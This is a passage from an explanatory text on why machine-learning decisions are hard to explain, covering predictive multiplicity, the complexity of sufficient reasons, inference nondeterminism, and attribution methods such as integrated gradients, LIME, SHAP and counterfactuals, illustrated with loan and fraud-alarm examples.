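Another method is to start from the average alarm, ½, and reveal the inputs one at a time. Revealing where the card is leaves the average at ½, so the card gets nothing. Revealing where the phone is then raises it to 1, so the phone gets the whole ½. In the opposite order, the card gets the whole ½ and the phone gets nothing. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives each input ¼. As with the debt in the loan network, the arithmetic provides no basis for choosing among these methods.

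The example still has a good explanation, which is that the card and the phone were in different countries. When inputs interact, their contributions cannot be listed separately, but a person can often name the combination instead. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible triples. Most of these combinations will have no name, like the mix of income, debt and years in the job in neuron A of the loan network.

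Designers can prevent inputs from interacting. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each input and adds up the results, so an engineer can draw each input's effect as a curve. But such a model could not learn the fraud rule, and its best prediction would be ½ for every payment.

### Equally good models that disagree about the same person

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Machine learning researchers also use the term underspecification, which means that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many possible models training will produce.

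For example, suppose that everyone in a lender's records pays half their income in rent. The formulas "2 × income" and "4 × rent" fit those records equally well. For an applicant who earns $40,000 and pays $20,000 in rent, both give a score of 8 (in the earlier units of $10,000), one because of the income and the other because of the rent. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) uses the term procedural multiplicity for models that differ internally, and predictive multiplicity for models that also differ in their outputs. The two formulas show predictive multiplicity when an applicant earns $40,000 but owns a house outright and pays no rent, since the income formula still gives 8 and the rent formula gives 0.

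*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured such disagreement on records used to predict whether people would be arrested again. It compared a baseline model with alternative models whose error was within 1% of the baseline's. For 44% of the people, at least one alternative gave the opposite prediction, and a single alternative could reverse the prediction for 17%. On similar data about violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people. These figures show how much the choice of model could matter, but ordinary retraining would usually change fewer predictions, because the study searched for models that disagree.

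In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy within each set of 50, except for two models in one set. Yet the share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on the random starting weights.

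The 50% figure counts an image if even one of the 50 models differs from the rest. Two models picked at random would disagree much less often. For well-calibrated networks, the expected rate of disagreement between two of them is about the same as their error rate, so two models that are each right 85% of the time should disagree on roughly 15% of cases. The disagreement was concentrated on particular images, and it fell when a larger network was more accurate. On breast ultrasound, a larger design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the cases they disagree on to a doctor, but this would not catch the images that all 50 got wrong in the same way.

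*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) draws a legal conclusion from the same problem. It says that if equally accurate models conflict strongly about one person, they arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall.

The lender's model can still be explained when an equally accurate model disagrees with it, because the disagreement does not change what the lender's model computed. Two linear formulas can disagree while both remain easy to read. But the disagreement does weaken the reason that the applicant receives. A lender might truthfully say that debt took 6 points off the score, even though an equally accurate formula would have granted the loan. The score can be explained from the model alone, but why the applicant was refused also depends on how the lender ended up with this model.

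### The difficulty of finding a short reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine learning system reject papers. An editor might tell an author that the system rejected the paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper. These two facts are a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about an input that determines the output regardless of the other facts. The complete input is always a sufficient reason, so the useful one is the smallest.

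A smallest sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of facts that guarantees the outcome, is easy to find for a linear formula. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a phone contract, and lends to anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four scores 11. The job alone guarantees only 5 points, but the job and the savings guarantee 8, so those two facts are a smallest sufficient reason. The method is to sort the facts by their points and add them from the highest down until they guarantee the outcome.

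Sorting does not work for a network, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Trying every set of inputs instead is slow. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion sets, and testing each one against every combination of the remaining inputs takes about 206 trillion runs of the network. At a million runs per second, that takes six and a half years, and each additional input triples the time.

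A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that one exists for every network. Some problems have methods whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, marked "quick" in the table below. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is believed to be harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved or collected these results:

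| Question about one case | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the output? | Quick | Quick | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | Quick | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Would changing at most k facts reverse the output? | Quick | Quick | Hard (NP-complete) |
| How many possible cases that share these facts get a yes? | Hard (#P-complete) | Quick | Hard (#P-complete) |

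*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains why networks do worst on the second question. Networks and decision trees both have exponentially many sets of inputs to consider, but for a network even checking one set is hard. For a decision tree, the smallest set of inputs that settles the output in every case can be found quickly, although finding the smallest set for one particular case is NP-complete. Accepting a reason that is only probably sufficient does not always help. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such a reason from which no fact can be dropped is NP-hard even for decision trees.

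Later work links this difficulty to interactions between inputs. In an additive model where each part uses a single input, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, though each check can be slow. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks if each part can combine even a small, fixed number of inputs.

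In one of their examples, a model adds two parts, the first using inputs 1 and 2 and the second using inputs 2 and 3. With inputs 1 and 3 fixed, the parts give −2 and 3 if input 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so inputs 1 and 3 determine the output. But someone who took the worst value of each part separately would get −4 and wrongly conclude that input 2 mattered. An exact answer requires considering the parts together. Refaeli and colleagues show that the shortcut is still useful because it is much faster and any set of facts that passes it is sufficient to determine the output, though the reason it finds may be longer than necessary.

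Some outputs have no short sufficient reason. Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are yes. Changing any single input reverses the output, so the only sufficient reason is the full list of 30 inputs. Yet one sentence describes the whole rule. An output that lacks a short sufficient reason may therefore have a short explanation of another kind.

The hardness results also concern the worst case, and the networks people use may be easier to explain. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes an attempt to speed up the search by merging neurons that behave alike and working on the smaller network. An applicant may also be happy with a reason that lists six facts when five would be enough. A program can find such a reason by starting from the full list and dropping facts as long as the rest still determine the output, although the result depends on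 the order. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, and the last row of their table shows why, since linear formulas are harder than decision trees on that question.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit of a different sort, on explaining everything a system does. Ignoring small terms, their inequality is

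surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

Surprise is the average number of bits of the correct output that the model fails to predict. Complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. A completely faithful explanation here means one that a computer could use to work out the model's probabilities for every input. If the task is writing long reports with a complexity of 100,000 bits, and the model has a surprise of 20,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 80,000 bits, or about 10,000 characters.

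That is only a few pages, so the inequality rules out a readable explanation only when the task is much more complex than this. It also does not rule out a short, true account of one output. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Outputs that a server may not repeat

An engineer examining an output would like to reproduce it. An operator can remove the randomness in a language model's choice of words by setting its "temperature" to zero, which makes it always take the most probable next token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

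In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test with a large Qwen model. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

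The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions still matters. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up long sums, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

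Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model chooses when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which one run favoured "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and another favoured "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that token onwards. The researchers ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. When they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on that test disappeared.

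One of the eight answers said "New York City" partly because of other people's requests and partly because the two phrases were nearly tied. For most purposes, the near tie is enough of an explanation.

Engineers can remove this cause, but the system then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow down every other request in its batch, cutting the server's throughput by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly kept repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

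By September 2026, two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offered such modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these modes did not always work. On a small Llama model, most of the modes they tested gave results that matched to the last bit. On a small Gemma model, every mode produced mismatches when the researchers varied the batch, split up the prompt or reused stored results. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the chosen word unchanged. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically, given some assumptions about the underlying software, that its scheduling and storage do not affect the results. It was slower than the two programs' ordinary modes.

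Retraining is another obstacle. Müller (2025) notes in *Deep opacity in AI* that the patterns in a learning system change as new data and feedback arrive. If an operator overwrites the old weights, nobody can rerun a decision made with them. Keeping old versions lets an engineer repeat the computation exactly, but as with the loan network, this does not give a reason for the decision.

### Deep opacity and explanation at a coarser level

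Müller uses the term deep opacity for cases in which even experts with the best methods cannot know the answer. His example is a collection of personal data. A hospital that releases medical records without names cannot tell what they will reveal once someone combines them with other records or invents a better method of analysis, so the patients cannot give properly informed consent.

This argument depends on an open future, but a loan refusal results from a finished calculation with fixed inputs and weights, so the argument does not show that the reason for the refusal is unknowable. It still applies to some questions about the refusal. If an applicant asks whether the score was indirectly based on their health, the lender may be unable to rule it out, because somebody might later discover that one of the inputs reveals an illness.

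A more general objection to all arguments from complexity is that scientists often explain complex systems by describing them at a coarser level. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tyre, but its pressure and temperature explain why it burst. Stein and Raidl give the example of predators and prey. There is no usable formula for individual predators' hunts, but biologists' equations for the total numbers of predators and prey explain why both populations rise and fall in cycles. Stein and Raidl end by suggesting that finding the right level of detail "might be a promising route" for machine learning too, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about a pipe dream.

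The objection is right that size, feedback and interaction do not make explanation impossible. But scientists had to discover which coarse quantities were useful for explaining other complex systems, and they have not finished doing this for neural networks. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by having concepts share neurons, so individual neurons may be the wrong units to study.

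Some philosophers reply that people can often do without an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method when other methods independently check its results. Such checks help an astronomer who wants to know whether an image is accurate, but not a loan applicant who accepts that the lender's model is usually right and wants to know what decided their own case.

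A coarse description can also be true without explaining a single case. The equations for predators and prey do not explain why a fox caught one particular rabbit. Pressure does explain why one particular tyre burst, because the tyre would have held at normal pressure. Likewise, a quantity explains a single output only if it made the difference in that case. Rounding made the difference for the eight answers that said "New York City", and no coarser description of the model would have separated them from the other 992.

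## How after-the-fact explanation methods work

The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates from 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that it became popular only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a paper about its XAI programme. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that DARPA drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It was meant for people who depend on a system's advice, such as intelligence analysts. Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, using more readable kinds of model, and experimenting on a finished model from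 the outside to infer an approximate explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek) reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on XAI and found that only 126 had tested their explanations on people.

An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Most of these methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. The loan network is small enough to try several of them by hand. The lender requires a score of 5, and the network gave a score of 1 to an applicant who earned $40,000, owed $20,000 and had spent one year in the job.

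### Saliency maps

A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the refused applicant, it is the three numbers in the linear formula that holds for small changes: 4 for income, −5 for debt and −5 for years in the job. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights, which stay fixed here.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to a network that labels photographs. Near a particular photograph I₀, they approximated the network's score for a label, such as "dog", by a linear formula:

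S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Each number in w belongs to one pixel, or to one colour of a pixel. A saliency map displays the sizes of these numbers as an image, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. A computer can produce the map in a single backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in photographs. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's contest, but their network had learned only from image labels, without being told where the objects were. The maps therefore tend to highlight the right part of a picture. But a map that highlights a dog does not fully explain the network's output, because it does not show what about the dog mattered.

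Gradients are accurate for small enough changes but can mislead about larger ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a mathematical example equivalent to this one. A lender awards up to one point for savings, in proportion to the first $10,000, and nothing for savings above that. An applicant with $20,000 gets the full point, but the gradient for savings is zero because having slightly more or less would not change the score. Someone relying on the gradient would conclude that the savings are irrelevant, although the applicant would lose a point without them.

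### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moving from it to the real input in a straight line. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the way. If x is the real input and x′ is the baseline, the attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

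where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In words, the method averages the gradient for that input along the path and multiplies it by the distance that the input moved. With no savings as the baseline, the gradient in the savings example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The savings moved by 2 units of $10,000, so they get a credit of 1, which is the full point. For real networks, a computer usually approximates the average from 20 to 300 points along the path.

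The choice of baseline affects the answer. Here are the attributions for the refused applicant with two different baselines:

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs at zero (score 0) | +16 | −10 | −5 | +1 |
| The same applicant with no debt (score 25) | 0 | −24 | 0 | −24 |

The two figures for debt are the same as earlier, 10 points from tracing the debt through the active neurons and 24 points from rerunning the network without it. They differ because the first concerns why the score is 1 and not 0, while the second concerns why it is 1 and not 25.

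Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for images, and a row of zeros in place of each word's embedding for text. The formula gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, the perfectly black parts of a panda get no credit for the label "panda".

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have. They used axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would separate a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation. One axiom, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Another requires an input that the model ignores to get an attribution of zero. A third, implementation invariance, requires two networks that always give the same outputs to get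 the same attributions.

These axioms guarantee that the attributions add up correctly, but they do not determine the baseline. The method's inventors also claimed that the axioms single it out, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples, and prove that four other sets of axioms do single it out. Because of implementation invariance, the method gives the same attributions to two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps. The attributions therefore describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not how the network computed it.

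The method can still expose faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that made it treat such atoms alike.

### LIME

Integrated gradients require access to a model's gradients. Outsiders usually lack that access, and some kinds of model have no gradients. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", requires only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

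LIME first splits the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes thousands of copies of the input with random pieces missing and runs the model on each copy. Then it gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Formally, it looks for the formula g that minimises

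Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, D is the distance between z and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as D grows. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation, and the term Ω keeps the formula short, for example by allowing at most ten words.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "not bad". (The numbers are invented.)

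| Text | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| not bad | 80% |
| bad | 10% |
| not | 40% |
| (no words) | 50% |

If all four texts count equally, the best linear formula gives "not" a score of +30 percentage points and "bad" a score of 0. If each missing word cuts a text's weight to a third, the scores become +50 for "not" and +20 for "bad". So "bad" appears either irrelevant or favourable, depending on a setting that few readers of the explanation would know about. For the actual review, the second formula's prediction of 75% is closer to the model's 80% than the first formula's 60%. No linear formula can fit all four texts exactly, because the effect of one word depends on the other.

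LIME therefore assumes that, near the input, the model is roughly linear in the chosen pieces. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model on the sampled copies and showing that figure to the user. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

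In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about atheism or Christianity. The model was correct on 94% of the test messages, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and that 99% of those were about atheism. This diagnosis is convincing, whatever LIME's faults, because the check confirmed that the pattern was in the data.

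### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when their contributions depend on one another. To apply it to a model, treat the inputs as the members and the output as the earnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs in a set F, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

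where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So the formula averages the input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

With two inputs there are only two orders, and the first bracket is always ½. For the fraud alarm that goes off when a customer's card and phone are in different countries, the card's value is

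φ(card) = ½ × [v(card) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(phone)].

The model cannot run with an input missing, so something has to take the missing input's place. One option is a baseline, as in integrated gradients. The customer's card is abroad and the phone is at home, so the alarm is 1. The table gives v for two different baselines:

| Known inputs | Baseline: card and phone both at home | Baseline: card and phone both abroad |
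|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Card only | 1 | 0 |
| Phone only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the first baseline, a customer at home, the card gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1, and the phone gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. Only the card's location differs from that baseline, so the explanation is that the alarm went off because the card was abroad. With the second baseline, a customer on a trip, only the phone's location differs, so the card gets 0, the phone gets 1, and the explanation is that the alarm went off because the phone was at home. The explanation changes with the baseline even though the model, the payment and the output stay the same.

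*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this idea into SHAP, which replaces the single baseline with averages, so that v(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the known inputs. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

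If the average applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has three years in the job, that applicant scores 10 under the first lender's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years. The refused applicant's score of 3 is 7 points lower, and SHAP attributes −2 to income, −3 to debt and −2 to years. Income gets a negative value because the applicant's income is below average, even though it added 8 points to the score. The negative value does not mean that more income would lower the score.

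Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, missing inputs get none, and an input's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This result applies only after someone has defined v, the value assigned to the model's output when only some inputs are known. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee originally defined v by averaging over cases that share the known inputs. In practice, it is easier to assume that the inputs are independent and fill in the missing ones from randomly chosen cases.

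The difference can be large when inputs are correlated. Suppose the card and phone are both at home for 90% of payments and both abroad for 8%, and each of the two possible mismatches accounts for 1%. The average alarm is then 0.02, leaving 0.98 to divide between the two inputs.

| How the missing input is filled in | Card | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| From payments that share the known input | 0.54 | 0.44 |
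| From all payments | 0.90 | 0.08 |

If the card is abroad, the phone is usually abroad too, so in the first row the card's location alone raises the expected alarm only to 0.11. The method in the second row ignores this connection and pairs a card abroad with phones from all payments, 91% of which are at home, so the expected alarm rises to 0.91. The first method can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one it does use. The second may run the model on combinations that never occur, where its outputs mean little.

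Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model predicts how many cheese rolls a kitchen can make from one bread roll and three slices of cheese. The output is 1, the smaller of the two numbers. With an empty kitchen as the baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to the bread roll, the scarcer ingredient, while Shapley values give each ingredient ½ because neither is useful without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function as an example, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

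The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so computers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure can produce these estimates as the coefficients of its formula, if it replaces the copies' usual weights with particular ones and drops the penalty for length.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about how to get the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people about a change that would have altered the decision. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

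To find such a change, they hold the model's weights fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from the person's real input x. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This process resembles training, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, so the programs that train networks can do it efficiently.

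Usually there are many solutions. Each of these single changes would get the refused applicant the loan from the second lender:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 5 |
| About $4,700 less debt | 5 |
| A new job, with the same income and debt | 6 |
| Five and a half more years in the present job | 5 |

To pick the smallest change, someone has to decide how many dollars count as much as a year in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical variation in that input, measured as the median distance from the median. If incomes typically vary by $20,000, debts by $5,000 and time in the job by four years, then the new job is the smallest change in the table. If debts typically varied by $25,000 instead, paying off $4,700 would be the smallest.

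Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect of this choice on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race. The network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a prediction well below average. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to average:

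| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by variation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by variation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first answer is useless, because American grade averages usually stop at about 4. The third is easier to explain, because it leaves the grade average unchanged. All three change the student's race, which shows that the prediction depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

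Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is its great advantage over an attribution. But the check covers only the current model, with the other inputs unchanged. In real life, a new job often comes with a different income, and the lender may replace the model before the applicant has paid off the debt. For photographs, the smallest change that alters a label is often too slight for a person to see. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same calculation. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that the altered input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

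### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence functions attribute an output to training examples instead of input features. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the finished model. If g₁ is the gradient of the error on the training example with respect to the weights, g₂ is the same gradient for the case being explained, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, the influence is g₂ · H⁻¹g₁. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive score means removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction, and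 a negative score means the opposite. The estimate assumes that the weights would move only slightly, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) leaves open how to measure the effect of a larger group, such as all the patients from one hospital. The formula also doesn't follow the course of training. Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny disturbances early in training make runs diverge, so actual retraining could give a different result from the estimate.

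### An impossibility theorem for attributions

People often use an attribution to predict how changing an input would change the output. They take a positive attribution for income to mean that more income would raise the output, and an attribution of zero to mean that income does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that neither inference is reliable for SHAP, integrated gradients or any other method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own part.

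Suppose a model's only input is income, and the baseline consists of incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (in tens of thousands of dollars), all equally common. If the applicant's income is 3, completeness allows only one attribution, which is the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline.

| Model | Score at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 5 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
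| Rising | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Falling | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Peaked | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | +2 |

The applicant gets the same attribution under the first three models, although a raise would increase the score under one, lower it under another and leave it unchanged under the third. Under the peaked model, the attribution is positive, but a raise to 4 would lower the score. The attribution depends on scores at incomes far from the applicant's, which cannot be used to predict the effect of a small raise.

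Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen for any input and any local behaviour. Take whatever behaviour near the applicant and whatever attribution you like, and there is a model that has both. It only has to behave as required near the applicant and then make up the difference elsewhere. Now suppose that someone has a rule for telling rising models from falling ones by their attributions. There is a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, so the rule must treat them alike. If it is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 10% of the time for every falling one. A biased coin would do as well. In the language of statistical tests,

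specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof requires a baseline that includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and a model that could be any of a fairly rich set of functions. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but linear formulas do not.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not establish how often an attribution will mislead someone about a particular real model. Training might rarely produce such awkward models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for one very simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in most of their tests on trained networks.

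A method can still be reliable for a narrower question if someone states that question first. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient correctly identifies whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times. For example, someone might want to know whether any of ten pixels in an X-ray's watermark affects a diagnosis. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. SHAP also correctly divides the gap between a particular output and the average under Shapley's rules, but the result can mislead people who use it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on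 patients' survival in the trial.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of inputs from most to least important. If two inputs are correlated, their order of importance may differ between equally good models, as with the lender that could use either income or rent. A ranking must then either change with the model or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. This limit is a serious problem for a lender that retrains its model every month and wants to publish a stable list of the most important inputs. It does not prevent anyone from ranking the inputs of one particular model.

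### What the methods are for in 2025 and 2026

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives some idea of where people use attributions now, with case studies from finance, a section on fairness audits, and a template practitioners can use to disclose that a ranking is unstable. It covers neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. The tree-based models are common for records like loan applications, where the inputs already have names. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* presents influence functions mainly as a way to debug models trained on data from the web, by finding the mislabelled or unusual examples behind a bad prediction. Neither paper counts users, so they are better evidence of what the methods are for than of how many people rely on them. An imperfect attribution can be good enough for an engineer looking for faults, who can follow it up by checking the data or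 rerunning the model, but a loan applicant usually can't do either.

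## Experiments that test explanations on models and on people

An explanation can match what the model computed, help someone with a task, or make people trust the model, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that debt was the problem. The explanation is faithful if debt lowered the score the model gave, and useful if it helps the applicant get a loan next time. It may also lead the applicant to trust the lender's system, but a false explanation could do that just as easily.

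Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers seldom know the real reason for a model's output, such as why a network labelled a photograph "bird". They get around this by damaging a model on purpose, planting a known answer in it, or comparing one explanation method with another.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps on Inception v3, a network that labels photographs. They replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they made new saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. A network with random weights cannot recognise birds, so a map that explains why the trained network answered "bird" should change a great deal.

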